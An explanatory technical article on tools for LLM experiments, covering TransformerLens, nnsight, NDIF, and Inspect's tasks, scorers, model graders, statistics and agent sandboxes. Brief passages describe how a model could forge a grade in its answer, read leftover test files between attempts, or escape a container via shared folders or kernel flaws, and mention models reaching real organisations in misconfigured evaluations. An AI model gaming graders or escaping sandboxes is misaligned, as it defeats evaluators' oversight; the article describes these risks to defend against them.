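# Shared tools for experiments on large language models: Inspect, TransformerLens, nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

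## What an experiment on a language model needs

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Researchers run experiments on these models to find out what they can do, how often they make mistakes, and which parts of the computation produce a given answer. Every experiment needs code, and experiments on the largest models also need hardware that many research groups lack. Four shared systems provide much of this code and hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a framework for giving a model tasks and scoring the results. TransformerLens and nnsight are programming libraries for reading and changing what a model computes internally. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded on its own machines and runs researchers' experiments on them.

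### From prompt to output scores

Most current language models are transformers. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several "heads" move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

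*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from and adding to a running vector called the residual stream, which is separate for each token. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. A change to the vector at layer 10 therefore carries forward to layer 11 and all the layers after it, unless one of them cancels it out, and most of the experiments below depend on changes carrying forward in this way.

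After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. To write a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

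An activation is any intermediate number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model from Meta, so anyone may download its trained parameters, or weights. It has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Saving the residual stream after every layer for a ten-token prompt therefore gives 10 × 126 × 16,384 numbers, or about 20.6 million. The vectors inside the MLPs are wider still, at 53,248 numbers per token in each layer. These are too many numbers to read by hand, so an experimenter needs code to pick out the few that matter.

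### Testing a model from outside and from inside

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model answers geography questions. She writes 200 questions and an answer key, sends each question to the model, and compares the replies with the key. If 150 replies are right, the model scores 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. This is a black-box experiment because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It also works on a commercial model that the researcher can reach only over the internet.

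The arithmetic is trivial, but the researcher has to decide how to word the prompt, whether to count "Paris, France" as "Paris", and what to do when the model refuses or the connection drops. If the answers are free text, she may need a second model to grade them. If the task is to break into a practice computer and find a hidden file, she also has to give the model tools and an isolated environment to use them in. The code that handles all this is called the harness.

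A score of 75% doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. To investigate that, a researcher can run a white-box experiment, which also reads or changes the model's internals. For example, the researcher might give the model a single question, alter one activation partway through the forward pass, and see how the logits change. Deliberately altering an activation in this way is called an intervention. It requires access to the running model, not just its text. Ordinary commercial interfaces don't give that access, so outside the companies that own closed models, white-box research is mostly done on open-weight models.

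The usual way in is a hook: a function that a programmer attaches to one part of a model and that runs whenever the computation reaches that part. PyTorch, the software library in which researchers run most open-weight models, has hooks built in, and they work on models that someone else wrote. Here is a short one, adapted from an example by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*:

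```python
def set_three(module, inputs):
    inputs[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

part = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
hook = part.register_forward_pre_hook(set_three)
output = lm(**tokens)
hook.remove()
```

The function at the top sets three numbered neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt (the `-1`). The next two lines select a part of the MLP in layer 16 and attach the function to it, so that PyTorch calls the function just before that part runs. The model then runs an ordinary forward pass. The last line detaches the hook. This step is easy to forget, and without it the change would carry over into every later run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that, in Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the", changing these three neurons is enough to invert the meaning of the output, so that the model continues with "lie", for instance, instead of "truth".

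This example uses a "pre-hook", which receives the input to a part of the model. An ordinary forward hook runs just after that part and receives its output. If the forward hook returns a new value, the rest of the pass uses that value instead.

Researchers also use hooks to read activations. To build a probe, a researcher runs a model on, say, a thousand statements labelled true or false, uses a hook to save the residual stream at one layer for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved vectors. She then tests the classifier on statements it has not seen. A probe that does well shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it, so it helps to combine probes with interventions. In a study that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews, for example, Marks and Tegmark used interventions to locate where Llama 2 represents the truth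 of a statement, then examined those activations with probes.

In steering, the hook adds a chosen vector to the residual stream on every forward pass to try to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards a more cheerful tone. A common way to get the vector is to subtract the average activations over gloomy texts from the average over cheerful ones.

### Activation patching

The intervention that recurs most in this literature is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to measure how much it matters for the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three forward passes:

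1. The clean run. The model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The corrupted run. The model gets "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run. The model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but a hook replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris" in the third run, the copied activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

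To put a number on "moves towards", researchers usually take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run, and compute:

$$\text{effect restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The result is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so this patch restores three quarters of the effect. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

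A real study repeats the third run for many activations. Patching the residual stream at each layer and each position of a ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,260 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching approximates the results with less computation. *Conversations* (2025), a study of steering, uses it to find influential activations. The method multiplies the difference between the clean and the corrupted activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every activation at once. They are only estimates because the method assumes that the model responds linearly.

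Patching results need careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were *necessary*. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone stops C. If either A or B is enough to make C fire, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect. The account for non-specialists in *PatchLens* (2026) is therefore a little too strong when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere, since the patched component may have held relevant information that has no effect without the other component.

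Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, but it can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so that it no longer favours either city, the difference goes from −1.0 to 0, and the formula returns 0.25 even though the patch carried no information about Paris. They suggest also looking at the two logits separately.

Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some studies add random noise to the landmark's embedding instead of swapping the landmark. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. The scale also varies from paper to paper. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) includes a test that starts from the clean run and blends in corrupted activations. In that test, 1 means the full effect of the corruption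 and 0 means the clean model, roughly the reverse of the convention above. Comparing a score such as 0.75 across two papers therefore requires checking which scale each one uses.

### Fitting the model into memory

All of this assumes that the researcher can run the model. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the weights have to fit into the GPUs' memory. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so its weights take up 810 GB at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. A high-end GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need eleven of them.

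In practice the number is higher. GPUs commonly come eight to a machine, which gives 640 GB, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running the 16-bit model on 16 GPUs across two machines. The computation also needs memory beyond the weights, sometimes a great deal. *Context is Key* (2024), which introduces a forecasting benchmark, reports that one method needed more than 24 H100s to run Llama 3.1 405B on a single question. The researchers did not have that many, so they left the model out of that test.

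Even a smaller model, such as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, takes 140 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for one GPU. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to 35 GB, and *Speed and Conversational Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model then runs on a single GPU with 40 GB. However, rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, so a white-box experiment on the compressed model is, strictly speaking, an experiment on a different model.

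### Four costs

Hosting is one of four burdens that the shared tools try to reduce. Another is writing the harness. Without a common framework, every team has to write a new one for every evaluation.

Code for an experiment also has to be adapted to each model. The hook above refers to `lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, which follows the Llama family's naming. A model with a different architecture may name or arrange its parts differently, and then the code breaks or, worse, runs and changes the wrong thing. A library can hide these differences from its users, but someone still has to write the code that handles them. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, calls adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of its earlier versions.

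Anyone who wants to check a result needs the same weights, the same prompts and the same scoring rule, and for a white-box study they also need to intervene at exactly the same place in the model. When a model is spread over many GPUs, the experiment's code often gets mixed up with the code that runs the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe that outsiders then struggle to reproduce the work without duplicating the whole set-up.

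TransformerLens is the oldest of the four systems, dating from 2022. It mainly reduces the work of adapting code, by letting researchers save, edit or replace activations in many different models through one interface. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024, provides most of the harness and records each run in a log, which makes results easier to check. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced nnsight and NDIF in a paper that first appeared in July 2024. With nnsight, researchers can write interventions for unmodified PyTorch models, which also reduces the work of adapting code. They can store an experiment separately from the machine that runs it, so that others can run it again. NDIF hosts large models, loading each one once for many researchers to share.

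## How Inspect defines and scores an evaluation

An evaluation in Inspect is a short piece of Python code called a task. A task has three parts: a dataset of questions, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer that grades the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which now develops Inspect together with a company called Meridian Labs, gives several short examples in its documentation. Adapted to the geography test of 200 questions from the previous section, a complete task looks like this:

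```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import csv_dataset
from inspect_ai.scorer import match
from inspect_ai.solver import generate

@task
def geography():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("geography.csv"),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

The file `geography.csv` is a table with a column named `input` for the questions and a column named `target` for the right answers. The `@task` line registers the function, so that Inspect can find it by name. The researcher then runs the test with one command, which also names the model:

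```bash
inspect eval geography.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

### One question from start to finish

Each row of the table becomes a sample, which must have an input. It can also have a target, a list of choices for a multiple-choice question, an identifier, and metadata, which is anything else the researcher wants to keep with the question. For example, a sample could have the input "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with only the answer" and the target "Canberra".

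Inspect first creates a task state for this sample. The state holds the conversation so far, the model's latest output and the sample's metadata. At the start the conversation contains only the question. Inspect passes the state to the solver, which can change it and then has to return it. The simplest solver is `generate()`, and the UK AI Security Institute prints its full source code, which is two lines long:

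```python
async def solve(state: TaskState, generate: Generate):
    return await generate(state)
```

The inner `generate` function sends the conversation to the model, adds the reply to the conversation and stores the reply as the output. The keywords `async` and `await` let Inspect work on other samples while this one waits for its reply.

The scorer then receives the final state and the target. By default, `match()` checks whether the reply ends with the target, ignoring case and white space. If the model replied "Canberra", the scorer marks the sample correct. Once all the samples have scores, metrics summarise them. The `match()` scorer comes with two metrics, accuracy and its standard error. Accuracy is the average score, counting each correct answer as 1 and each incorrect one as 0.

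A solver can also call the model more than once. In one of the Institute's examples, the prompt allows the model to reply `NEED_HINT` instead of answering. If it does, the solver looks up a hint in the sample's metadata ("It is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C"), adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. Inspect's built-in solvers include `chain_of_thought()`, which rewrites the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and `self_critique()`, which sends the answer to a model for criticism and then asks for a better answer. A task can chain several of these.

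A score therefore depends on both the model and the solver. A model that can ask for hints will probably get more capitals right than the same model without them. Researchers often want to measure this kind of difference, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* guide describes a `--solver` option that replaces the solver and leaves the dataset and the scorer unchanged. The task's author can put any preparation that every solver needs in a separate setup step, which the option doesn't replace.

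Inspect takes other settings from the task's own code, a function that modifies an existing task, the user's environment variables, and the command that starts the run. Each overrides the ones before it. Two people can therefore run different experiments from the same task file, for instance because one has a forgotten setting in a project file. To avoid this, a researcher can put the whole configuration in one file, or export it from the log of an earlier run. Options on the command line still override that file.

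### Solvers, agents and tools

The documentation's home page lists Inspect's building blocks as datasets, agents, tools and scorers, but further down it defines a task as a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Both lists describe the same design, in which an agent can take the place of the solver. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, letting it act and see the results until it submits an answer. Tools are functions that the model can request, such as a calculator or a command line, and the solver or agent makes them available to the model. Replacing `generate()` in the geography task with `react(tools=[bash()])` would turn it into an agent evaluation, but it would also need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run the commands.

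Earlier documentation listed only datasets, solvers and scorers, and its first example was a chain of prompting steps, not an agent. In 2024, tasks received their solvers through an argument called `plan`, which still appears in old code. The UK AI Security Institute then credited the idea of solvers and task states to OpenAI Evals, an earlier evaluation framework.

### One task on many models

The geography task does not specify a model. Inspect connects to models through model providers, each of which is code for communicating with one service or piece of software. The first part of the name after `--model` selects the provider. `openai/gpt-6-luna` sends the questions to OpenAI over the internet, while `hf/meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf` downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the researcher's own machine with Hugging Face's software.

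The UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* guide lists built-in providers for companies that make closed models, cloud platforms such as AWS Bedrock, companies that host open-weight models, and local software such as vLLM and Ollama. The local providers also include TransformerLens, which is useful for experiments that combine evaluation with access to activations. Many other services copy the format of OpenAI's interface, and a researcher can usually reach these through Inspect's generic provider. For the rest, she has to write a new provider.

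The provider layer can't make all models accept the same settings. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and researchers often set it to 0 to make answers more repeatable. Anthropic's current models always reject this setting, and OpenAI's reject it while their reasoning mode is on, which is the default from GPT-5.5 onwards. Inspect then drops the setting and prints a warning. A command with `--temperature 0` therefore runs without an error on both an open-weight model and a current Claude model, but only the open-weight model runs at temperature 0. Random seeds, which some providers accept to make sampling repeatable, have the same problem.

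Inspect can also run one model under two configurations, such as low and high reasoning effort, and treat each configuration as a separate model. This is useful because reasoning effort can affect a score as much as the choice of model can.

### Parallel requests, retries and caching

Sending 200 questions one at a time would be slow, so Inspect sends many at once. The provider usually sets the limit, since commercial services cap each customer's requests and refuse any above the cap. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Concurrency* guide, Inspect starts with 20 simultaneous requests per model and doubles the number until the provider first refuses one or the number reaches 100. After a refusal, Inspect cuts the number by a fifth, for example from 80 to 64. It then waits at least 15 seconds before cutting again, and raises the number by 5% after each round without a refusal.

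Server faults and timeouts temporarily stop the number of requests from growing but don't reduce it, because sending fewer requests doesn't repair a broken server.

In both cases Inspect sends the failed request again. It waits 3 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to a maximum of 30 minutes. By default there is no limit on retries, so an overnight run can continue after a long outage, but it can also hang for hours on a service that isn't coming back. Users can limit the number of retries or the total time.

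Researchers can also have Inspect save the model's replies and reuse them. This helps someone who is still correcting a scorer avoid paying for the same answers on every run. The cache is off unless the user turns it on, and saved replies expire after a week by default. Inspect reuses a reply only if the model's name and address, the conversation, the generation settings, the available tools and the repeat number are all the same.

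Providers often use a short model name, such as `gpt-5.5`, for the newest version. If the provider updates the model on Tuesday, a cached run on Wednesday still returns Monday's answers because the name hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* guide recommends names that include a date, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`.

### Scoring by matching text

The cheapest scorers compare the reply with the target as text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* guide describes several, and they can disagree about the same reply. `exact()` tidies up both texts and requires the whole reply to equal the target. `match()` looks for the target at the end of the reply, unless the user picks another position. `includes()` accepts the target anywhere. `answer()` is for prompts that tell the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and its answer, and it compares only what follows that word. Applying these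 rules to four replies to the question about Australia gives:

| Reply | `exact()` | `match()` | `includes()` | `answer()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | correct | correct | correct | incorrect |
| Canberra is the capital | incorrect | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| Sydney, not Canberra | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect |
| ANSWER: Canberra | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |

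Two of the four scorers accept the third reply, which is wrong, and three reject the second, which is right. Each scorer suits a particular prompt, so none is best in general. `exact()` works if the model reliably replies with the answer alone, and `answer()` works if the model reliably follows the instruction about the last line.

The `answer()` scorer is a ready-made pattern scorer. The general version, `pattern()`, takes a regular expression, a formula that describes a piece of text, and compares the text that matches it with the target. For example, `\d+` matches a run of digits, so it picks out "42" from "The answer is 42". Unlike exact matching, scoring by pattern lets a model reason at length before it answers.

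If the expected pattern is missing, Inspect marks the reply incorrect and records the reason as an invalid format. A model that names every capital correctly but omits "ANSWER:" therefore scores zero. Some researchers will want this, since following instructions is part of being useful. But those measuring knowledge of geography should check how many of the failures have that note.

The same number or formula can be written in different ways. `match()` has a numeric mode that ignores currency signs and thousands separators, so "$1,500" matches "1500". Another scorer, `math()`, uses algebra software to recognise that 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x are the same.

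### Scoring with a second model

Open-ended answers can be worded correctly in too many ways for any of these methods to work. One of the Institute's sample questions is how to store passwords securely, and the target includes strong hashing algorithms with salt, but a good reply might phrase this differently. Inspect's `model_graded_qa()` scorer therefore gives the question, the target and the reply to a language model to grade. The grading model reasons about the answer and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and Inspect uses a pattern to extract the letter. A related scorer, `model_graded_fact()`, checks only whether the reply contains a particular fact.

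If the user doesn't choose a grading model, Inspect has the model under evaluation grade its own answers. This default is particularly bad for comparing two models, because each has a different grader and the stricter one will score lower for the same answers. Adding `--model-role grader=<model name>` to the command gives every model the same grader. A task's author can also make the task stop with an error if nobody has chosen a grader.

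A grader can be a panel of several models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide specifies that a grade wins only if more than half of the panel gives it. If one model on a panel of three returns something unreadable, the other two must agree for the sample to get a score.

The grader reads the model's reply, so a model could try to influence its own grade by writing "GRADE: C" in its answer. To guard against this, Inspect accepts only the last grade in the grader's output. It also surrounds each part of the grading prompt with markers that contain a random code, generated after the model has replied, so the model can't forge them. This makes the grading prompt different every time, so cached grades can't be reused and grading the same answers again may give different results.

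Grades can also vary because graders usually run at their provider's default temperature, which is often above 0. A borderline answer can then pass on one run and fail on the next. Setting the temperature to 0, if the model supports it, reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it.

### How often model graders err

To measure a grading model's errors, researchers have people grade some of the same answers. People and the model can agree very closely on short factual questions. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator graded 50 answers from each tested model for each of three types of question. The annotator agreed with the grading model on 98.0% of answers to questions with one right answer, 99.3% where several answers were right, and 100% for ambiguous questions. The comparison used only one annotator, who followed the same guidelines as the grading model.

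Legal questions turned out to be harder. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded GPT-4o's answers with the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them, and compared their grades with those of a grading model:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grading model: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The human graders agreed with the grading model on 88.3% of the answers. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers, the humans alone accepted another 10.8%, and the model alone accepted 0.9%. GPT-4o therefore scored 72.0% by the human grades and 62.1% by the model's. The grading model tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, which the human graders accepted.

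*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Graders that compared answers with a reference made 71 errors in 624 answers, or about 11%. They were too strict in 66 of these cases and too lenient in 5. Most of the overly strict grades occurred where the reference answer was incomplete, so the errors were partly due to the dataset.

This suggests checking the failures first when time is limited. In the legal study, about 28% of the answers that the model graded as failures were correct according to the human grades (10.8 out of 37.9), but only about 1.4% of those it graded as passes were wrong.

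Model graders can be lenient on other tasks, though. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged how relevant texts were to a search query, and every model tested graded higher than humans much more often than lower. A correction developed for one kind of task could therefore worsen the results of another.

A comparison between two models may still be sound if the grader is equally strict with both, but it can mislead if the grader's errors fall more heavily on one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* includes 48 comparisons between pairs of rules on different groups of answers. When a DeepSeek model graded on a five-point scale, its systematic errors worked against the difference that people had found in 29 of the 48 comparisons. That number fell to 4 when the model named only the type of error and a fixed table converted it into a score. On a full set of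 pilot answers, all the graders still led to the same choice as the human grades, but the choice was reversed in some of the smaller groups.

### Which samples count

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes failures of the model from failures of the evaluation tooling. A wrong, empty or misformatted answer is the model's failure and counts as 0. If the scorer crashes or the grading model returns an unreadable verdict, the tooling has failed, so the sample gets no grade and Inspect leaves it out of the average.

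Leaving out unscored samples can change a score noticeably. Suppose a model gets 140 of the 200 geography questions right and 50 wrong, and the grader returns nothing usable for the other 10. Inspect reports 140/190, or 0.737, whereas counting the missing ones as wrong would give 0.70. Leaving them out is reasonable if the failures are random, but if the grader fails mostly on long, confused answers, the score is too high. Inspect records how many samples each average includes. If either number is below 200 when two models are compared, their averages may cover different questions.

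By default, a run stops when any sample has an error that retries have not fixed. Users can instead set an error tolerance, and can tell Inspect to retry failed samples or to grade whatever the model produced before the error.

### Repeated runs

Most models give different answers when asked the same question again, because they pick each token partly at random. Inspect can run every sample for several epochs, or repeats. It combines the scores for each sample using a rule called a reducer, then averages the results across samples.

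Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 3 of 5 epochs. The default reducer, the mean, gives 0.6. The mode, which takes the most common result, gives 1. Two other reducers estimate how the model would do with only two attempts. The five epochs form ten possible pairs. Nine pairs include at least one correct answer, so `pass_at_2`, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, gives 0.9. Three pairs consist of two correct answers, so `pass_k_2`, the chance that both attempts succeed, gives 0.3.

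All of these describe the same five answers. `pass_at_2` makes sense if someone can check the answers and keep the right one, as a programmer can by running tests. `pass_k_2` is more relevant if the model has to answer correctly every time. A published score needs to come with its reducer, because 0.9 and 0.3 could otherwise look like results from very different models.

### Standard errors

The 200 questions are only a few of the geography questions that the researcher could have asked, and another 200 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary for this reason. For a model that gets 140 right, the score is 0.70 and the standard error is

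$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} = 0.032$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy. Here that is 6.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 76%. If the researcher repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

Inspect calculates the standard error by default and the interval on request. For right-or-wrong scores, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide recommends a different formula, the Wilson interval, which here gives almost the same result (63% to 76%). The choice of formula matters more for small tests and extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

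The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the test has five questions on each of 40 countries, and a model gets either all five right or all five wrong for each country. The test then has only 40 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40), or 0.072, more than twice the formula's value. Real tests fall between these two extremes. Inspect's `stderr(cluster="country")` adjusts for this if each sample's metadata names its country.

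Epochs reduce the standard error only to the extent that the model's answers vary between them. If a model had a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, five epochs would reduce the standard error from 0.032 to 0.014. If it always got the same 140 right and the same 60 wrong, the standard error would stay at 0.032, because repeating the test would add no information. Inspect handles both cases correctly as long as it combines each question's results across epochs before calculating the standard error. Users can switch that step off, but the ordinary standard error then treats five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 separate results, which can make the score look more precise than it is.

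The standard error doesn't include the grader's mistakes either. In the legal study, the model's grades gave a score almost ten points lower than the human grades did, and more questions of the same kind would not have removed the difference.

### Comparing two models

Now suppose a second model takes the geography test and gets 150 right, a score of 0.75. Its standard error is 0.031. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

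$$\sqrt{0.032^2 + 0.031^2} \approx 0.045$$

The difference, 0.05, is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Comparing them question by question removes much of that shared variation. Suppose both models got 130 questions right and both got 40 wrong. The second model alone answered 20, and the first alone answered 10. Score each question +1 if only the second model got it right, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (20 − 10) / 200 = 0.05, the same difference as before. Its standard error is

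$$\sqrt{\frac{(20 + 10)/200 - 0.05^2}{200}} = 0.027$$

The difference is now 1.84 standard errors from zero, much closer to the 1.96 needed at the 95% level but still short of it. The confidence interval runs from −0.3 to +10.3 points, so the data are barely compatible with no difference.

If the same proportions held in a larger test, the paired difference would reach the 95% level at about 230 questions, while the unpaired calculation would need about 610 for each model. The paired calculation requires the result for every question, which a table of overall scores doesn't give. Inspect saves these results in its logs and can export them as a table with one row per sample. A researcher can therefore also pair a new model with one that somebody else tested earlier, if the questions, solver and scorer were the same.

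## How Inspect runs agents and records what they do

The geography test needs only one model call per question, but repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer usually takes many. Inspect's standard agent for such tasks, `react()`, uses the ReAct method, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

In each round, Inspect sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. A language model can only produce text, so it acts by replying with a tool call, a structured request such as "use `bash` to run `ls`". Inspect runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model calls the `submit()` tool or the run reaches a limit.

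### A coding task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The function gives every February 28 days, so it is wrong in leap years. Without its import lines, the task could look like this:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def passes_check():
    async def score(state: TaskState, target: Target):
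        await sandbox().write_file("check.py", CHECK)
        result = await sandbox().exec(["python", "check.py"], timeout=30)
        return Score(value=CORRECT if result.success else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def fix_dates():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="days_between() in dates.py fails in leap years. Fix it.",
            files={"dates.py": BUGGY},
        )],
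        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=passes_check(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

`BUGGY` and `CHECK` stand for the text of two short Python files. `BUGGY` contains the faulty function. `CHECK` calls it on 28 February and 1 March, and stops with an error unless the answer is 2 days for 2024 and 1 day for 2023.

Before calling the model, Inspect starts the sandbox, here a Docker container with its own files and processes. The task has no configuration file for the container, so Inspect uses a standard one with Python 3.12. It copies `dates.py` into the container, and if the sample had a setup script, Inspect would run that next. The run might then go as follows:

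1. The model calls `bash` with `cat dates.py`, and Inspect returns the text of the file.
2. The model calls `bash` again to rewrite the function with Python's own date library.
3. It runs the new function on a few dates, and Inspect returns the results.
4. It calls `submit()` with a short message, such as "Fixed".

The scorer ignores that message. It writes `check.py` into the container, runs it, and marks the sample correct if the program finishes without an error. The scorer adds the file only after the agent has stopped, so the model can't read or change the tests.

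That protection disappears if the researcher allows several attempts. With `react(attempts=3)`, Inspect runs the scorer after each submission and lets the model continue if the answer is wrong. After one failure, `check.py` is still in the container, where the model can read the expected answers. To prevent this, the scorer would need to delete the file before the model continues.

A real evaluation also needs to handle the 30-second timeout more carefully, because it can expire either when the model's function loops forever or when the container has stopped responding. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives sample code for scorers that counts an infinite loop as a wrong answer and reports an unresponsive container as an error.

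### Keeping the agent going

Models sometimes write that they will call a tool but don't call it, so when a reply contains no tool call, `react()` adds a message asking the model to continue, or to submit if it has finished. The researcher can also have Inspect retry a request that a provider's content filter has blocked. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* guide recommends `react()` as the baseline for more complex agents, because hand-tuning an agent to do better across varied tasks is hard.

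A long run can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. By default, the agent then stops. With compaction on, Inspect instead shortens what it sends to the model, for example by replacing earlier messages with a summary. The agent still keeps the full history, so a researcher can read it afterwards.

### What a sandbox isolates

Inspect runs tools in the same process as the rest of the evaluation, outside the sandbox. Only the commands that a tool sends to the sandbox, such as `cat dates.py` above, run inside it. The `web_search()` tool can therefore reach the internet even when the container has no network connection. A researcher who writes her own tool has to decide which parts of its work to send to the sandbox.

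UK AISI's *Sandboxing* guide lists several kinds of environment, and UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* page adds more. The main ones differ in what separates the model's commands from other computers and files:

| Environment | Examples | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own file system | `local` | None |
| Containers on one machine | Docker, Podman | Separate files and processes, but the same operating-system kernel as the host |
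| Containers on a cluster | Kubernetes | As above, with the containers spread over many machines |
| Virtual machines | Proxmox, Vagrant, EC2 | A complete operating system with its own kernel |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to the hardware. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its container. A program in a virtual machine would also have to get past the software that runs the machine. UK AISI warns against relying on restricted user accounts inside a container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container. But virtual machines take more work to set up, and the date task hardly needs one. UK AISI recommends choosing a sandbox according to the risks of each evaluation.

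Every sample gets its own sandbox, so one run can't leave files behind for another. A sample can also have several sandboxes. In a hacking test, for instance, the agent can work in one container and attack another named `victim`.

Network access depends on the configuration. If the researcher supplies none, Inspect generates a configuration that cuts the container off from all networks. Her own configuration file replaces the generated one completely, including the network setting. This file keeps the container offline:

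```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    mem_limit: 0.5gb
    network_mode: none
```

Without the last line, Docker gives the container outbound internet access. The evaluation would still run normally, so the researcher might not notice.

An agent could also escape its container through a shared folder. If it can write to a folder on the host, it could change the configuration file there and give later samples more privileges. Inspect blocks writable shared folders unless researchers explicitly allow them, but this check doesn't cover containers that researchers start with special privileges. Researchers can also require a person or another model to approve tool calls before Inspect runs them.

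No framework can guarantee isolation, because isolation depends on how people configure each evaluation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Limits on a run

An agent can get stuck and repeat the same useless commands for hours. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* guide describes caps on messages, turns, tokens, cost and time for each sample. When a sample reaches a cap, Inspect stops the agent and scores whatever it has produced, nearly always as "incorrect". But in the date task the scorer tests the file, so a model that has repaired the function but not yet submitted still passes.

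The date task allows 30 messages. The system prompt and the instruction use two, and each round adds the model's reply and a tool result. After 14 rounds the conversation has 30 messages, and Inspect doesn't call the model again. A model that calls two tools in every round adds three messages per round and reaches the limit in its tenth. A limit on turns avoids this difference, because a turn is one call to the model, however many tools the model requests.

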